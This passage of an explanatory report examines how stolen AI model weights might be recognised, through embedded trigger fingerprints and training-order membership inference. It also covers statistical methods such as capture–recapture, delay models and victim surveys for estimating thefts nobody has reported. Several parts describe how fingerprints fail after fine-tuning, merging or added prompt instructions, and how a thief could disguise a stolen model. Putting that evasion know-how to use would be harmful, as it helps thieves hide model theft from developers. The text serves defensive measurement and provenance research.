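| Removing 30% of the weights | – | 68% |
| Removing 40% of the weights | – | 17% |

These changes can also damage the model, so a thief may not want to make changes as large as those in the last rows. A simpler method is for the thief to add instructions to every user's prompt. In one test by Nasery and colleagues, this cut the share of working triggers from 99% to 55%, but training the model to expect such instructions brought the share back to more than 98%.

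Other trigger designs have done worse, and the results don't always agree. In *DNF* (2026), an older scheme called HashChain fell to 0% after fine-tuning, while another, Instructional Fingerprinting, stayed at 100% and also survived merging well. But in *KinGuard* (2026), a version of Instructional Fingerprinting was unreliable after fine-tuning and quickly disappeared in merges. A developer would need to test its own triggers on its own model before relying on them.

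Triggers can also go off by accident. Cui and colleagues cite a study in which triggers in plain English went off accidentally about 60% of the time when they appeared at the end of a longer sentence. Their own triggers never went off by accident in tests across 12 languages.

A trigger can pass from one model to another through distillation. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a mark spread across a model's ordinary answers on a chosen subject. A student model trained on those answers could inherit the mark, although five older schemes failed the same test. Such a mark would help a developer catch distillation, but finding it in a rival's chat service would not show whether the rival had stolen the weights or only collected answers.

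### When there is nothing to test

An investigator needs the suspect model's file to compare weights, and needs to be able to question the model to compare answers or try triggers. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model on its own computers gives outsiders neither kind of access.

Unlike an exploit, a stolen model can be used without exposing it to outsiders. APT31 had to use Jian on other people's computers, where Lockheed Martin could find it. A spy agency can use a model to summarise intercepted messages without the file ever leaving its data centre, and the model's answers might not get out either.

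Text alone can sometimes be enough. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the fact that models memorise later training examples slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle their training data at random, so an unrelated model should show no sign of the order. The researchers can therefore calculate exactly how likely a match would be to arise by chance. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models that they could query, and for all but six that probability was at most one in 100 million.

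When researchers had only text, they searched it for phrases from the training data and checked whether more of them came from later examples. This needed a lot of text. For one unaltered model, they usually found nothing with 640,000 tokens. With 1.28 million, they typically got a result that chance would produce about once in 40 tries.

Another version needs only a few hundred tokens of text, but the developer must repeat the last part of training several times with the data in different orders. The developer then checks whether the original model assigns the text a higher probability than the retrained copies do. Repeating the training would be expensive for a frontier model. In tests on very small models, the method stopped working once the thief had fine-tuned the model on about 1% as many documents as the developer had used in training.

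A government that used a stolen model to write millions of social media posts might therefore reveal the theft if investigators could tell which posts came from the same source, but a government that used it only for internal analysis would not.

### Would a state publish a stolen model?

Dave Banerjee's blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, which he describes as hastily written, argues that a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because the developer could easily recognise its model, for instance with a secret trigger, and the theft would then harm the state's diplomatic relations. Banerjee also doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to the model, because Russia has too few AI chips to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model had not yet been released, the developer could release its best model and win back the customers.

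Banerjee thinks a state would gain more by using the model quietly. It could remove the safety training and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. If the model was good at AI research, it could also speed up the state's own research. The state might also sell the weights to another government, although Banerjee doubts they would be worth much if the best freely available models were only a few months behind.

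He is probably right that a developer would recognise its model. If someone published the weights, the developer could compare the file with its own and wouldn't need a trigger. Even without the original weights, users worked out within days that miqu resembled Mistral's model. Only Anthropic could check the numbat upload this way, but it would need to read just a small part of the file.

The diplomatic consequences are less certain, because recognising a model doesn't reveal who stole it. The NSA could presumably identify its own tools when the Shadow Brokers released them, but no government has publicly proved who the group was. According to Schneier on Security's *Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014* (2021), they were probably hackers affiliated with the Russian government. If so, a state published valuable stolen files anonymously.

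Banerjee mostly considers what the thief would gain, but a state might publish a stolen model to hurt its rival. A government with few AI chips could get little use out of a frontier model, while publishing it could cost an American developer a lot of business. Publishing would also give the model to the government's own enemies, and the developer would probably tighten its security, which could end further thefts. These are good reasons to hesitate, but they may not outweigh the benefit to a state that is far behind.

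Whoever holds stolen code or a stolen model also loses less by publishing it as time passes. Microsoft had fixed several of the flaws the Equation Group exploited a month before the Shadow Brokers' April 2017 release, so those exploits were already less valuable. Stolen weights keep working after publication, but they lose value as better models appear. A state that would not publish a stolen model while it was the best available might release it two years later to embarrass the developer.

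Banerjee's argument about selling access assumes that the state would compete with OpenAI for the same customers. In a country where people can't easily use American services, a local company could offer a disguised copy without matching OpenAI's prices. The company would still risk discovery, because the developer could open an account and run the tests. Fine-tuning, extra instructions and filters would make the model harder to recognise, but the company couldn't be sure it had removed every trigger.

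APT31 and Buckeye both seem to have used the American tools for years without publishing them, as Banerjee would predict. But publishing an exploit gets the flaw fixed, a reason for secrecy that does not apply to stolen weights. The two groups are therefore only modest evidence about what a state would do with a stolen model.

Banerjee's reasoning supports the view that only a small share of thefts by states become public, though not that none do. It also suggests that better fingerprints could make thefts harder to count. If thieves believe that a developer will recognise its model anywhere outsiders can query it, more of them may keep it on their own computers. Fewer stolen models would then be discovered, even if thieves took just as many.

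## Estimating the unseen cases from overlapping lists, delays and surveys

If a thief never lets outsiders examine a stolen model, nobody can recognise it. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from a record without finding any of them, using how much separate lists overlap, how late reports usually arrive, or what victims admit in confidence. A US Senate inquiry into military contractors produced some of the best public data of this kind on hacking.

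### What each agency knew

US Transportation Command (TRANSCOM) relies on private airlines and shipping companies to move American troops and equipment around the world. In April 2013 senators began investigating how much the command knew about hacks of those companies. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*, published in 2014, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke in at least 20 times in a single year, and TRANSCOM knew of two of the intrusions.

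The committee found the 20 intrusions in two ways. First, it asked 11 contractors about intrusions during the first half of 2013. Eight knew of none, and the other three reported 32, of which US officials linked 11 to China. Second, it asked government agencies, and the FBI or the Defense Department knew of at least nine others. TRANSCOM had heard of two of the 20, one from each source. The "single year" is approximate because one of the 32 intrusions happened in August 2013.

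The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors* compares what different parts of the government knew about 79 contractors between June 2012 and May 2013.

| Agency | Cases it knew of | Linked to a state | Match with the FBI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 20, at 16 companies | 15 | – |
| Air Force Office of Special Investigations | 13 | 11 | All 13 are on it |
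| Defense Security Service | 8 | 7 | Same companies, but perhaps not the same intrusions |
| Defense Cyber Crime Center | 10, at 6 companies | 8 probable, 2 suspected | Same companies, but perhaps not the same intrusions |
| TRANSCOM | 1 | 1 | On it |

The FBI's 20 cases include some that led it to warn a company but may not have been successful break-ins. Nine of its 15 state-linked cases were confirmed successes.

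Even the number of cases known to the government is uncertain. Neither the Defense Security Service nor the Cyber Crime Center could tell the committee which of its cases the FBI also had. The total could have been anywhere from 20, if the FBI had all of them, to 38, if no case was on more than one list.

### Why nobody joined the lists

In 2010, TRANSCOM began adding a clause to its contracts that required companies to report certain intrusions. By August 2013, more than 80 companies were subject to the clause, but TRANSCOM had received only two reports, both from companies that thought they didn't have to report. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the Senate Armed Services Committee read it as TRANSCOM had intended. One company accounted for 24 of the 32 intrusions in the committee's questionnaire. Its contract included the clause only as an option, which TRANSCOM had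 never taken up.

The agencies also failed to tell TRANSCOM. The FBI often didn't know that a victim was a TRANSCOM contractor, and TRANSCOM didn't give it a list of contractors until January 2014. The Air Force investigators and the Defense Security Service needed the FBI's permission to pass on its information but never asked. The Cyber Crime Center normally withholds the names of companies that report to it, and TRANSCOM had not asked for any.

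Someone had noticed the intrusion in each of these cases, so better detection would not have helped TRANSCOM. The information was lost later, in reporting and recording.

The report also says that between 2008 and 2010 the Chinese military took emails, documents, passwords and source code from a TRANSCOM contractor. The public report does not name the company, so a researcher who added this theft to a list of private thefts would count it twice if it was already there under the company's name.

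### Estimating a total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. Later they catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This is capture–recapture. With n₁ cases on one list, n₂ on another and m on both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

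The method works for things other than animals. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions that researchers have used it to estimate the number of faults in a large program.

In the invented example from earlier sections, researchers know of 12 thefts that ended in public release and 8 that stayed private. Suppose the 8 come from two lists of 5 thefts, one from court cases and one from security firms' reports, with 2 thefts on both. The estimated number of private thefts is 5 × 5 / 2, or 12.5. By this estimate, researchers have missed four or five, and the public share falls from 60% to 49%.

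With so few cases, one match more or less changes the estimate a lot. If the lists had 5 and 4 thefts with only 1 in common, they would still contain 8 different thefts, but the estimate would be 20 and the public share 38%. With no matches, the formula divides by zero, so the data set no upper limit on the total.

Chance could also mislead researchers badly. Even if there were 60 private thefts, two random lists of 5 would share at least 2 of them about one time in 20. The two matches in the first example are barely compatible with that total, which would make the public share 17%.

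The Senate inquiry's lists are larger, but they don't produce a usable estimate either. The FBI had 20 cases, and the committee asked the Air Force investigators only which of those they knew about. They knew about 13. The investigators also said that they always tell the FBI about intrusions they discover. All 13 cases were therefore bound to be on the FBI's list, however many break-ins both had missed. The formula gives 20 × 13 / 13 = 20, which implies that the FBI had missed nothing.

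The comparison with the Cyber Crime Center is a little better because companies report to it directly. All six of its victim companies were among the FBI's 16, so the formula gives a total of 16. But six matches are weak evidence, because if the FBI had missed 39% of the victims, making the total 26 companies, there would still have been about a 5% chance that it had all six. Only nine of the 79 contractors belonged to the Center's reporting programme during the period, so the result is little evidence about the other 70. The Center also belongs to an FBI-led task force for sharing such information, so it is doubtful that the lists were independent.

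An estimate of intrusions, as opposed to companies, depends on how many of the Center's ten cases the FBI also had, and nobody recorded enough detail to find that out. The estimate is 20 if the FBI had all ten, 40 if it had five, and 200 if it had only one.

### When the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a theft's chance of being on the other. In another invented example, an intelligence agency knows of 20 code thefts and a security firm knows of 12, with 6 on both lists, which gives an estimate of 40 thefts. If the agency tells the firm about three more of its cases, the firm's list grows to 15 and the overlap to 9. The estimate drops to about 33, although the number of thefts hasn't changed. Agencies and security firms often exchange such tips, so an underestimate is likely. The estimate can also be too high, because a company that has told one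 agency about a theft may see no need to tell another.

The analyst also has to recognise when two entries describe the same theft. If they spot only 3 of the 6 matches in this example, the estimate doubles to 80. They could easily miss matches when agencies withhold victims' names and security firms use different names for the same hackers.

The third assumption is that every theft is equally easy to detect. In reality, careless thieves tend to end up on both lists and careful ones on neither. The overlap then makes the lists look more complete than they are. If λ is the chance that a particular theft appears on each list, and λ varies from theft to theft, the formula will on average give roughly

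N × (average of λ)² / (average of λ²)

The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so, apart from chance error, the result can't exceed N. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, prove that such differences bias a two-list estimate downwards. In one of their examples, the two lists together contain 20% of all cases, and the formula gives only five-ninths of the true total. If there were 900 thefts, the lists would contain 180 and the estimate would be 500.

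Some thefts may have no chance of being detected. Suppose thieves commit 50 careless thefts, each with a 60% chance of appearing on each of two lists, independently, and 50 that leave no trace. Each list will contain about 30 thefts, with about 18 on both, so the estimate is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50, which is the number of careless thefts alone. The estimate would be the same if 5,000 thefts had left no trace.

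For this reason a capture–recapture estimate is usually best treated as a minimum. Even a minimum for total thefts would lower the upper limit on the share that is public. But the estimate can be too high when the two lists mostly cover different kinds of thief. For example, insiders might commit 50 thefts and states another 50. If courts record half of the insider thefts and 2% of the state thefts, and security firms record 2% of the insider thefts and half of the state thefts, each list has about 26 cases and they share only one. The formula then gives 676 thefts instead of 100. Analysts could avoid this by making a separate estimate for each kind of thief, if they had enough cases of each kind.

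### The dispute over modern slavery

Researchers have used a version of this method to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery. With more than two lists, the method is called multiple systems estimation, and it can account for some pairs of lists sharing more or fewer cases than chance would predict.

The best-known estimate helped prepare the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015. Lists from police forces, charities, local authorities and others included 2,744 potential victims in 2013, of whom only 221, or 8%, were on more than one list. From these overlaps, Bernard Silverman and colleagues estimated a true total of 10,000 to 13,000.

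Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, argued that this range was much too narrow. The original researchers had used the data to choose which pairs of lists needed an adjustment, then calculated the range as if that choice were certain. When Whitehead and colleagues adjusted for all ten pairs, the central estimate stayed near 11,300, but the range widened from 9,889–13,063 to 6,155–20,761. They also pointed to two Dutch estimates for 2014, 14,026 to 23,874 and 7,040 to 8,450, which don't overlap, so at least one must be badly wrong. They concluded that nobody should use the method for this purpose.

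Vincent, Bales and colleagues (2020) published a reply, *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation*. Silverman (2019) had already tested the method in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* and found that all the existing versions were unstable on real data, sometimes dramatically. He proposed a new version that was more stable on the data he tried.

The critics' most serious objection is that the method needs an assumption about how the unseen cases relate to the seen ones, and data on the seen cases can't test it. Binette and Steorts agree that the assumption is untestable, but they found a way to check the method's accuracy on part of the data by treating a single list as if it were the whole population. For example, local authorities knew of 94 potential victims, 40 of whom also appeared on other lists. The researchers hid the local authorities' list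 and tried to estimate that total of 94 from the overlaps among the other lists.

Binette and Steorts tried four methods in ten such tests, and the methods' typical estimates were between 16% and 41% too low. Their 95% ranges contained the right answer only 60% to 90% of the time. Binette and Steorts called the results highly encouraging, since most estimates were fairly close and the lower limits were almost always below the truth. But every person in these tests was on at least one list, so the tests can't show how the methods handle victims whom nobody could have found.

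The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner, who advises the UK government, still supports multiple systems estimation. The Commissioner's *Modern Slavery Prevalence Estimation in the UK* (2025) recommends it as the cheapest and least biased way to estimate the overall total. The report compares five UK estimates, which range from 8,300 to 136,000, partly because they used different methods and definitions. It also asks the Home Office to stop merging several referrals of the same person into one record, because merging destroys the information about overlap.

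People who compile lists of software thefts could easily make the same mistake. When they remove duplicates, they should still record every source that independently reported each theft. The slavery debate suggests that these records could achieve little on their own, since experts still disagreed about whether data on 2,744 known cases could rule out a total of 20,000.

### Allowing for late reports

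Insurers face a simpler kind of missing case. A customer may suffer a loss in December and claim for it in March, so at the end of the year the insurer has to set money aside for losses it hasn't heard about, called "incurred but not reported". If 40% of claims usually arrive within three months, and 20 have arrived in that time, the insurer can expect about 50 in total.

Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, applied this idea to US data breaches. They collected publicly reported breaches from 2018 to 2023 and calculated the number of months between each breach and its report. Their model lets both the number of breaches and the pattern of delays change over time. They fitted it to reports received by the end of 2022, then checked its forecasts against the 2023 reports.

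The forecasts were good. By the end of 2022, organisations had reported 75 breaches that took place that February. The model predicted that the number would reach 77 within a year of the breaches, and it did. It predicted about 1,720 breaches for the whole of 2022, and there were about 1,680. It was less accurate for some months, such as September, when it predicted 184 breaches and there were 162. Even so, its average error was less than a sixth of the standard insurance method's. The paper's stated total of 859 breaches over six years needs correcting, because its own monthly figures for 2022 alone add up to about twice that.

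Xu and colleagues left out breaches that took more than a year to come to light. That makes sense for an insurer's annual accounts, but it would remove many of the cases that matter here, such as the intrusions at Symantec, NXP and OpenAI. A model that excludes such cases would predict that almost all breaches come to light within a year, because its data contain no longer delays.

Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) studied breach notices that companies had to send to the attorneys general of eight US states in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*. They found that reporting delays were getting longer. After allowing for late reports, they found that the number of breaches was fairly stable before 2020 and rose afterwards. A raw count would understate the recent rise because many of the latest breaches have not yet been reported.

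To draw this conclusion, they had to assume that the share of breaches companies eventually report stays constant, much as Quetelet did for crime. They chose state notices partly because each state's reporting rules had changed little over the period. To show how much the rules can matter, they cite Australia, where notifications rose by 712% in the first year of a mandatory scheme. More hacking alone could not plausibly explain an increase that large.

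Both papers correct for late reports, but not for cases that are never reported. If thieves steal code from 100 companies and 30 of the thefts eventually become known, a perfect delay model will predict 30. Researchers could use the model to see that a low count for the most recent year is probably temporary, but not to learn anything about the other 70 thefts.

Both also rely mainly on breaches of personal data, which have much stricter reporting rules than thefts of code or weights. The usual delay for customer records is therefore a poor guide to the delay for a stolen model.

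### Asking the victims

A confidential survey can uncover thefts that companies noticed but never announced. The Senate committee's questionnaire, a small example, revealed 32 intrusions, only one of which TRANSCOM had known about.

It also shows how hard it is to generalise from such answers. The 11 contractors reported an average of 2.9 intrusions each, which would mean about 230 across 80 contractors. Without the one company that reported 24, the average falls to 0.8 and the total to 64. The committee did not pick the 11 at random, so both totals could be far off.

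Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft criticised surveys of cybercrime losses on similar grounds in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). If one person in a survey of 1,000 falsely claims to have lost $50,000, and researchers scale the results up to 200 million people, that answer alone adds $10 billion to the national total. Other people's mistakes won't cancel it out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

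A survey that only counts thefts avoids the problem of huge dollar figures, but false reports can still inflate its count when the crime is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 companies have lost source code and only 4 of them know. If 2% of the other 990 wrongly answer yes, perhaps because they had a break-in and assume their code was taken, that adds about 20 false reports. The survey would count about 24 victims instead of 10, even though it missed six of the real ones.

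Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, regularly asks companies about theft, espionage and sabotage, and lets them answer that they only suspect an incident. In its 2024 survey, 81% said they had been victims in the past year and another 10% suspected it. Symantec could truthfully have answered that it suspected theft after its 2006 break-in. The 81% covers everything from stolen laptops to industrial espionage, so it can't be used as a rate of code theft.

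The other 9% in Bitkom's survey include both companies that had no thefts and companies that haven't noticed theirs. The Senate committee made the same point about the eight contractors that reported no intrusions. Companies may also misjudge who attacked them. One TRANSCOM contractor could not tell whether four of its intrusions came from a state-linked group, and the Defense Department later concluded that they did.

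Some writers use a rule of thumb instead of a survey. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) cites industry estimates that between 3% and 30% of breaches become public. Applied to the 8 known private thefts in the invented example, those estimates would imply between 27 and 267 private thefts, and a public share between 4% and 31%. The range is doubtful because it describes breaches in general and dates back to 2012. Westland also writes that victims seldom detect effective breaches, so it is hard to see how anyone could have measured the total.

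### What could work for model weights

Capture–recapture needs lists with several cases in common, but the Fireworks AI intrusion is the only publicly known one involving privately held weights. Intelligence agencies may have longer classified lists, which they could compare without publishing victims' names. Researchers in New Orleans did something similar for slavery, and Silverman notes that the analysts received only a table of overlaps, with the organisations labelled A to H. The agencies would first need to keep records that can be matched, unlike those in the Senate inquiry. They would also have to allow for tips that pass between them.

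Delay models are even less suitable, since they need many past cases to establish the usual delay. A survey is more promising because there are so few leading developers that an agency could ask all of them rather than choose a sample. It could also check their answers against logs. If the answers were confidential, the survey could include thefts that developers had noticed but not announced.

That could make an absence of reported thefts much more informative. By the earlier formula, 3/(np), no recorded thefts at five developers over four years gives an upper limit of 1.5 thefts per developer per year if the recording probability p is 0.1. If developers notice half of all thefts and report those in confidence, p rises to 0.5 and the limit falls to 0.3.

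The hard part is finding out what share of thefts the developers notice, which they could measure by staging some. A company could hire testers to copy dummy weight files out of its systems without warning the security team, then count how many attempts the team catches. This is a form of capture–recapture in which the company knows the exact number of attempts because it staged them.

If the team caught 12 of 20 test thefts, the best estimate of p would be 0.6, although with so few tests the true value could plausibly lie between 0.36 and 0.81. If those figures applied to all five developers, the upper limit would be between about 0.2 and 0.4 thefts per company per year. That would be far more informative than anything in the public record.

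The result would apply only to thieves about as skilled and patient as the testers. A foreign intelligence service might spend a year inside the network before copying anything, or recruit the employee who reads the alerts. If the developers noticed only one in ten of its thefts, the limit for that service would still be 1.5 per company per year, however well the security teams did against the testers.
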